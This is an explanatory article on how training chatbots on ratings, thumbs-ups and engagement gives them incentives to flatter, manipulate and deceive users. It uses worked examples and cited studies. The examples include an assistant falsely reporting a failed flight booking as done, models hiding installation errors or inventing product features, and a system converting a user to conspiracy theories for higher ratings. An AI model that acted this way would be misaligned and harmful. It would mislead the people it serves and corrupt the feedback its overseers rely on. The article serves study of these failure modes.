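# Incentive effects of training language models on user feedback and engagement

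## How a chatbot is trained on people's reactions

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI first train a model on a very large collection of writing, then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this adjustment uses ratings. Someone judges the model's responses, and training makes the kinds of response that rated well more common. In early systems, the judges were mostly paid workers. Companies can also use signals from their own customers, called user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a long conversation, a return visit or a purchase. A response can earn a thumbs-up because it helped the person, but also because it flattered them or hid a mistake.

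### One response through training

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible response. Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter whose second paragraph repeats the CV, and asks whether the letter is ready to send. Early in training, the policy might praise the letter and tell the user to send it, or point out the repetition and suggest a cut, depending on chance.

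OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate every response by hand, so a second model, called the reward model, does most of the rating. It learns to predict how people would judge a response, and its scores are then used to train the first model, called the policy.

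*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this arrangement to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked competing responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

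A policy that chases the score alone tends to go off the rails. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and a glut of special characters among the symptoms. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

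average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the price of drift. Lambert calls this the most popular form of restraint as of 2026. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write out: take each response's starting probability, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Say the starting model praised and criticised the letter equally often, and the reward model scores praise one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy praises about 2.7 times as often as it criticises. With β at 0.5, the ratio is about 7.4.

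The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, whether or not the change is an improvement. It is largest for responses that the starting model almost never wrote, so it strongly discourages gibberish but does little to discourage praise, which most chatbots write readily before this training.

In a commercial product, the score usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. In April 2025, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an update to its GPT-4o model, but began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Companies now also train on text that models generate from written principles, though *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says human feedback is still central.

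### How reactions become scores

Common practice is to collect comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(a rater prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model scores the praising response at 2 and the critical one at 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks the praise is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Lambert points out that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the prediction. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the praise and 1.31 if the rater picked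 the criticism. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

The result is a prediction of what people will choose. If 73% of raters prefer the praise, its fitted score is one point higher, regardless of how good the letter is.

Some products occasionally show users two responses and ask which is better, but users normally see one response and either react or don't. With this kind of feedback, the reward model predicts the probability p of a positive reaction, and the loss is −log p if the user reacted positively and −log(1 − p) if not. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted such a model at Meta to the heart emoji that users can leave on a message. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, so the team raised the share of hearted examples to 10% in a training set of one million. They labelled every message without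 a heart as zero, so a user who found an answer useful and closed the app without reacting produced the same label as a user who found it useless.

Training can also skip the reward model. KTO, a method from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains the language model directly on responses individually labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat a leading method that needs pairs of responses. This matters for user feedback because a running product collects single labels in bulk.

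### Annotators and users

About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They mostly judged responses to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the labellers could not see the context in which anyone would read the response. A labeller looking at the job application would not know that the applicant had an hour left before the deadline.

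The applicant does know, but works without instructions, has no duty to check anything, and may well have asked because they could not judge the letter themselves. The letter is also their own, so criticism of it stings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users also see only part of what a chatbot does, for instance when it operates another program for them. Lambert records an open question, prompted by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the responses at all. The worry is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise where the facts or the user's interests call for correction.

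When users give the feedback, the policy also has more information about the person judging its response. Users' messages reveal a good deal about their opinions, their mood and what they hope to hear, whereas a prompt written by someone else reveals nothing about the annotator rating the response. Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input, so its prediction of a heart reaction could depend on who seemed to be asking as well as on the answer.

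In the chat logs studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), users complain often, especially in later turns, and rarely give praise. The paper's subtitle calls such feedback noisy as a learning signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with or without a user-style comment on the problem. A small model fixed 43% of the answers without the comment and 78% with it, while a larger model fixed 86% and 96%. They then took the cases where the larger model had fixed the error only with the comment, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two revisions. It chose the corrected one just 55% of the time.

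That is decent evidence that people notice things automated judges miss. But the study was about repairing single answers, and the team trained no model on the feedback. The gains from feedback looked similar on real conversations (26% to 53% for the small model), but there the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The real comments also had to be sorted first, and a filtering model classified about 48% of them as applicable to anyone asking the same question. The rest were personal, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan.

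### What companies measure, and why

Paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks, as a small one. Clicks from users cost the provider nothing, arrive continuously, and come from the people the product is supposed to serve. Han and colleagues base their main argument on this last point, saying that annotators following a company's guidelines may care about different things from everyday users. Williams and colleagues add that companies are also drawn to user feedback because it could help fit responses to each person's tastes, and because training for satisfaction or use suits the company's interest in revenue.

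An approval signal is an explicit reaction to a response, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. It doesn't record the views of users who don't click, or anything that happens after the reaction. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a job application the chatbot helped write before the employer has replied.

Engagement metrics track how much people use the product. Han and colleagues mention two that a company could train on: whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user comes back the next day. Neither records the user's reason. An applicant who gets a usable letter in one exchange scores lower on conversation length than one who needs twelve, and a user may return because they were satisfied, out of habit, or because their problem is still unsolved. At Meta, approval and engagement were correlated. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day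 was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week. This may simply be because people inclined to like chatbots give more hearts and also use chatbots more.

A persuasion reward depends on a change in what someone believes, buys or votes for. One example is a shopping assistant's training score that rises with each sale. This score doesn't measure whether the product suited the buyer or whether the assistant's claims about it were true.

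Ouyang and colleagues had already noted this conflict of interest in 2022, writing that a business building on OpenAI's models might want to maximise time on its platform, "which is not necessarily what end-users want".

### Incentives without desires

Training a chatbot on hearts can lead it to behave in ways that earn hearts without making it want them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. On this definition, the job-application policy has an incentive to flatter if flattering responses score higher than frank ones, even if the policy doesn't represent the score, the user's vanity or anything else.

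Training can also create an incentive in this sense without producing the behaviour it rewards. Training may be too short, there may be too little data, or the policy may never happen to produce the response that would have scored best, so training cannot reinforce it. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" more narrowly, for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

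The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* takes this distinction further. In its example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation came just before it, which is probably a routine for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The presses strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot already has such thoughts and acts on them. The argument covers common methods such as PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, but other alignment researchers have questioned how far it holds for more capable systems. The definition of incentive applies either way, because it concerns which behaviours training strengthens, not what happens inside the model.

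### What people signal, endorse and need

A click records a reaction at one moment. The same person might judge the response differently a month later, and could be wrong either time about what did them good. Ouyang and colleagues, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, note that a model can be aligned with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and that these are all different. User feedback mostly captures revealed preferences, meaning what people choose in practice.

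Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that risked leading users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare; the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect users' settled wish to defer to the chatbot.

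In about 50 instances, people sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it soon after, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their later judgement would have corrected their first reaction. In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had affirmed, and had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, sometimes losing money or getting into legal trouble. Most of that group expressed no regret and went on believing, and many would probably have said afterwards that the chatbot had helped.

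## Why rewarding approval also rewards influencing the person

By the time someone rates a chatbot, it has already influenced what they have seen, what they believe, how they feel and what they want, all of which affect the rating. A response can therefore earn a better rating by serving the person better or by changing the person who rates it.

### Two routes to the same click

As chains of cause and effect, the routes look like this:

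response → what happens to the user's problem → rating

response → what the user sees, believes, feels or wants → rating

An assistant uses the upper chain when it finds a cheaper flight and the lower chain when it calls an expensive flight cheap. Many good answers use both, since a clear explanation works by changing what the reader believes, which is a legitimate form of influence.

Ordinary reward maximisation adds up everything that reaches the rating, whichever way it came. Under REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules, the adjustment to the model after each response is proportional to

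rating × gradient of log π(response | conversation)

where π is the probability the policy gave to the response. The gradient is the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make that response more likely, and the rating sets how far to shift them. A thumbs-up enters as a 1. If a lie earned it, it is still a 1, and the push is just as strong. Putting a reward model in between changes little, because the reward model learns to predict the same clicks.

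Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give the general version of this argument in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the reward the designer intended from the reward the system receives, and use a causal diagram to trace every path from an action to the received reward. Some paths go through the task, but others go through the process that produces the reward, and a system that exploits one of those can score well without doing the task. They call this reward tampering. In one type, feedback tampering, the system influences how people's feedback trains or updates its reward function.

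In a toy example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent in a grid should bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. The reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user would correct it, but the agent can also step on tiles that switch each object's value between plus one and minus one. The agent scores highest by avoiding the correction, setting both values to plus one and collecting everything. In a variant, the reward function stays fixed and the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A chatbot that tells a user a failed task succeeded is doing something close to this. Flattery is harder to classify. It can earn the same thumbs-up by changing the user's opinion of their work or by exploiting a taste for praise they already had, and Everitt and colleagues do not count exploiting a badly chosen reward as tampering.

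If no path in these diagrams runs from an action through the rater to the reward, influencing the rater cannot increase the reward. If there is such a path, influence may increase it, but according to the paper the diagrams can't show by how much, because that depends on actual people.

### A booking that failed

Suppose a travel assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant can report the failure or say the booking went through. The percentages in this example are invented to show the logic.

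| | Thumbs-up if the user rates at once | Thumbs-up if the user rates after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report of failure | 20% | 20% |
| False report of success | 90% | 5% |

If the assistant lies about a fraction q of its failures, and users rate immediately, its expected thumbs-up rate across all the failures is 0.20 + 0.70q. This is highest at q = 1, so training favours lying every time. The user has no seat on the plane either way, so the gain of 70 percentage points comes entirely from what the user believes. If users rate after the trip, the expected rate is 0.20 − 0.15q, which is highest when the assistant never lies.

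If nine in ten bookings succeed, and a true report of success also earns a thumbs-up 90% of the time, an honest assistant averages 83% overall (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%). One that lies about its failures averages 90%. Repairing the tool so that no booking fails would also give 90%, so a company that tracked only the thumbs-up rate could not tell whether the tool had been repaired or the assistant was lying.

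A few late ratings would not make the honest report score higher than the false one. If a share d of ratings comes after the trip and the rest come immediately, the false report scores 0.90 − 0.85d, which stays above the honest report's 0.20 until d passes about 82%.

The delay helps here because the user learns the outcome at the airport, and nothing the assistant wrote can change it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this the difference between foresight and hindsight. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on the user's forecast of how things will turn out, which the assistant's words have shaped. They used immediate ratings to train a small model to advise simulated shoppers. The shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while the measured value of their choices fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.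 Williams and colleagues, also using simulated users, saw models learn to lie about failed bookings.

Researchers have tried delaying ratings, among other remedies. This only helps if users learn the truth before they rate, and most of the Claude users who had acted on conspiracy theories continued to believe them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The false report rates so well because the user sees the same confirmation whether or not a booking exists. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse how training works in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the episode by the value they expect under that belief. Each episode has a true value, G, and an apparent value to the rater, G_obs. Training on these ratings maximises the average of G_obs.

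They split the gap between the two into an overestimation error, max(0, G_obs − G), and an underestimation error, max(0, G − G_obs). On average, then,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and people overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if people underestimate it less but its true value is lower, meaning that it sacrifices true value to make its work visible. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could summarise the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the full hour on the summary, the advisor is better informed but the project suffers.

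By the main theorem, one of these failures must occur whenever training on appearances leads away from the best behaviour. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose the policy that looks best has higher apparent value but lower true value than the policy that is best. By the equation above, the policy that looks best must then have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with lower true value is overjustification.

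Two small examples about installing software show how the rater's level of suspicion determines whether training rewards hiding errors or padding the output. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. If the rater seldom suspects this, suppressing errors earns the best ratings. In the second, a successful installation is silent by default, but the assistant can switch on a long, detailed log that the user would prefer not to read. If the rater distrusts silence, printing the log earns the best ratings. Lang and colleagues ran both examples with synthetic raters. The points at which the trained behaviour switched matched their calculations exactly in the first example, and in all but four settings in the second.

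These worlds are tiny, and their raters judge consistently by what they believe, which the paper calls an optimistic assumption because real people are less consistent. The raters also don't know the policy they are rating. A perfect reasoner who did know it would, on average, rate correctly even without seeing anything. A traveller who knew that an assistant writes "booked" after every attempt would not treat the word as evidence, but someone who has had three conversations with it can't know that.

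### When the person changes

Lang and colleagues keep the rater's values fixed and vary only what the rater can see. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) also let the values change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give each person a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can score differently depending on that state, and the system's actions can change it.

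In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them the first time and scores them −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores the same material +100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. If training adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and looks at least three steps ahead, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Yet Bob, as he was at the start, would have wanted the system never to show him this material, even if he later came to like it.

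Asking Bob for a single verdict at the end makes the problem worse, because the converted Bob gives it. The initial −100 is never counted, so converting him is rewarded even if training optimizes only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this case, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

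The same problem arose earlier with recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data a system receives caused by the system's own behaviour. This can happen because individual users' interests change or because some kinds of user leave.

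A chatbot can also raise its average rating by driving away users who rate it poorly. If half of its users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the other half 40%, the average is 60%. If the chatbot's manner makes the second group leave, the average rises to 80%, even though the chatbot hasn't served anyone better or changed anyone's mind.

None of this establishes which influence is wrong. A collision warning system also changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Carroll and colleagues construct a second example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's, in which a fitness assistant nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired but approves of it once she has energy. Many people would call that help, although Carroll and colleagues worry that it might be paternalistic. Because the numbers in the two examples are identical, a rule based only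 on those numbers cannot permit one and forbid the other. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead leaves the causal path through users' preferences out of the objective.

### How far ahead training looks

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Training that scores each response separately has a horizon of one step.

A short horizon removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward now and raises it later. If Bob rates each item by the preferences he had when it arrived, a system with a horizon of one is trained only on the −100, so it has no incentive to influence him. Likewise, such training gives a chatbot no incentive to annoy someone today in order to make them dependent on it by next month. Carroll and colleagues also prove a converse for simple cases with two possible states of mind, where the change is permanent. If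 the long-run average rating after the change is higher than any available without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

A longer horizon does not always strengthen the incentive to influence the person, though. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off. Influence earns more in total than leaving the person alone only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

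A short horizon still rewards anything that sways the next click. Clickbait works at a horizon of one because users lose trust only later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but it may also reward building a compulsive habit. A chatbot is rewarded immediately for agreeing with an opinion the user has just revealed, or for giving a false report about a booking.

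The horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice and that users keep changing for other reasons. By the same reasoning, scoring a chatbot's responses by whether the user comes back the next day gives it a horizon of at least a day.

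Selecting between models can also lengthen the time horizon of the incentive. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender that learned from one click at a time. They then trained 20 of them in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Each recommender's learning rule and the measure of success stayed the same, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The researchers had built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the results don't show how easily real readers change. They do suggest that a company could reintroduce a long-horizon incentive by using weeks of usage data to choose between chatbot versions, even if it trained each version on single responses.

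### Does the model have to want approval?

One objection is that trained models may not pursue thumbs-ups, though the argument so far treats them as if they do. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses the reward without the completed task over the completed task without the reward. The travel assistant would qualify if it reliably chose a thumbs-up and no booking over a booking and no thumbs-up. The essay expresses doubt that the usual training methods produce such agents, but a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

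If the essay is right, it weakens the prediction that a model trained on thumbs-ups will seek them by new means, such as tampering with the system that records them. The booking calculation still holds, because it doesn't assume that the model has a goal. Training could simply leave the model with a habit of writing a confirmation after a failed tool call. If the company removed the rating button, a model whose goal was to get thumbs-ups would no longer have a reason to lie. A model with the habit would still write false confirmations, so it is hardly safer for the traveller.

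Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as an event that the system can cause and that raises its reward. They leave open whether the system needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit this. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which also counts influence that arises as a side effect, as long as every best-scoring policy produces it.

The training process and the model's own aims may also be harder to separate in systems that keep learning. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that, once in use, an agent with a training cut-off only selects actions, while feedback also continues to shape a continual learner. A chatbot retrained every few weeks on new ratings falls somewhere between the two.

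### Does training find only what the model tries?

The other objection is that training cannot reinforce behavior the policy never produces. For example, if the assistant never tells a user that a failed booking succeeded, the 90% does not enter the data.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are *present*, *revealed* and *pursued*. An incentive in the sense used so far is present. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The two-route argument shows only that incentives are present.

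How much protection this offers depends on how rare the behaviour is at the start. Suppose the starting model falsely reports success after one failure in a thousand, the reward is the chance of an immediate thumbs-up, and a false report scores 0.7 higher than an honest one. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a false report by e^(0.7/β). If β is 1, the odds roughly double, and the model falsely reports success after about two failures in a thousand. If β is 0.1, the odds rise nearly 1,100-fold, and it does so after about 52% of failures. The probability would stay at zero only if it started at exactly zero, and language models rarely assign zero probability to a fluent sentence.

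The objection is therefore strong against elaborate schemes that a model is unlikely to produce by chance, such as a campaign over many weeks to make a user dependent, but weak against a one-sentence lie. Williams and colleagues started with a model that already had safety training and used only random sampling to find new behaviour. When simulated users rewarded harmful responses, the model learned to give them within a few rounds.

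A model's good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't show that the incentive is absent. In the simulated recommender, selection between models increased the drift in users only among learners more than 60% accurate. Among weaker learners, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training.

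## How a small preference for agreement grows during training

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. Muscle doesn't turn into fat, but some models will agree with the user some of the time. If ratings slightly favour agreement, training on those ratings can make these models agree nearly always.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in human ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and fit with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs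 was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

The team then optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2 in two ways. When they sampled up to 32 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often, but during reinforcement learning the policy repeated them more often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

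### From scores to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases agreement and when it reduces it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They begin with the KL-penalised objective and the formula for its best policy from the first section, but their β is one divided by the β used there, so a larger value now means that training pushes harder. In their notation,

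trained probability = starting probability × e^(β × score) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's responses.

Suppose the starting model agrees about the muscle 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Every agreeing response scores 1.0 and every correcting response scores 0.5. At β = 2, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × e^2 = 2.22 and correction gets 0.7 × e^1 = 1.90, so the trained model agrees 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90) = 54% of the time. At β = 6, with the same scores, the weights are 121 and 14, and the trained model agrees 90% of the time.

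The same calculation works for any behaviour g that one can measure in a response. Its average after training is the starting model's average of g × e^(β × score), divided by Z. Subtracting the average before training gives the paper's first theorem:

change in g = Cov(g, e^(β × score)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's responses, is positive when responses with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

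change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among responses that agree, and m₀ is the same average among those that don't. In the example at β = 2, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12, or 24 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge has little agreement to amplify. That holds for moderate optimisation, but strong enough optimisation makes a rare behaviour much more common, as with the false booking reports. At β = 6, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 17% of the time.

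### Average scores and rare high scores

When β is small, e^(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the change is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses)

The difference in brackets is the mean gap. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if the mean gap is positive and falls if it is negative. In the example, the gap is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 agreement rises by about one percentage point.

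As optimisation gets stronger, the outcome depends more on the highest scores than on the averages. Suppose agreeing responses still score 1.0, but nine in ten corrections score 0 and the best one in ten score 5. Corrections still average 0.5, so the mean gap is still 0.5. At β = 0.1, agreement rises slightly, to 30.8%. Above a β of about 0.3, the excellent corrections reduce agreement below its starting rate, and at β = 1 it is down to 7%. A few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can have the opposite effect.

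Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all, by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N method, the change in a behaviour is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing response scored even slightly above every correction, the method would return a correction only when all N samples were corrections. Starting from 30%, agreement would rise to 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

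This may help explain the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning weight the reward model's scores differently, and the team applied them to different starting models and prompts, so the same reward model could increase a behaviour under one method and reduce it under the other.

### How raters' preferences enter the score

Optimisation can only enlarge a gap that the scores already contain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores equals ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the first. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, can't create a gap between agreement and correction. Only mixed pairs can, so Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as

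B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where P is now the probability that the rater picks the agreeing response. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, B equals the mean gap in the learned score. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters picking agreement 62% of the time. In the muscle example, then, a 62–38 preference among raters is enough to produce a model that agrees 90% of the time at β = 6.

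Even if raters pick agreement in most mixed pairs, the gap B can be negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces agreement.

Real choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so the learned gap can be negative even when B is positive, as a four-response example in the paper shows. The paper also proves that the gap must be positive if B is large enough compared with the formula's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the error averages two percentage points, the gap must be positive whenever B is above 0.125.

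Raters who prefer agreement with a false claim may find it kinder, or they may hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, thumbs-up data would be especially prone to the bias, because it nearly always comes from the person who asked.

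### Do real reward models have the gap?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the 2023 study's test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

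The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The team next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the gap favoured it and fell on the others. This shows that a gap measured on one model's responses also applies to another's. It is not a demanding test of the theory, because the reward model that defined the two groups also chose the winning responses. In a separate comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, but this was a single pair of models.

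The measured gaps may also reflect more than agreement, because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions and may have differed in warmth, confidence or length. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for these differences. *ELEPHANT* (2025) suggests that they could matter. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, the preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

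### A penalty for agreement

If the scores favour agreement by a known amount, training can subtract it. With a penalty λ on agreeing responses, the odds of agreement in the muscle example become

(0.3 / 0.7) × e^(β(1.0 − λ)) / e^(0.5β)

The odds stay at their starting value of 0.3 / 0.7 only if the two exponentials cancel. That requires 1.0 − λ = 0.5, so λ = 0.5. Agreeing and correcting responses then both score 0.5, and the model agrees 30% of the time however large β is.

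For scores that vary within each group, the paper gives the penalty as

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Subtracting the mean gap is not always enough. If half of the agreeing responses scored 2 and half scored 0, their average would still be 1.0, but at β = 2 the required penalty would be 1.16. Subtracting only 0.5 would leave agreement at 62%.

This penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing response, so training still favours clear answers over muddled ones, both among responses that agree and among those that don't. As a result, the trained policy is closer in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced than any other policy that agrees no more often than the starting model.

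The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so training needs a way to recognise false beliefs as well as agreement. Agreement can be hard to detect when a response endorses a claim through selective framing or omission, and a policy trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

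Even a perfect penalty only prevents an increase, so the person with the muscle question would still get the wrong answer three times in ten. The starting rate can be much higher. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised training on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores ranged from 51% to 92%. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model.

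*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for OLMo 3. On its measure, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Each training example paired a chosen response with a rejected one, and the sycophancy of the models that wrote them predicted the effect. If this finding holds, preference training can pass on sycophancy even when no rater has favoured a sycophantic answer.

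### Do raters prefer agreement when it is wrong?

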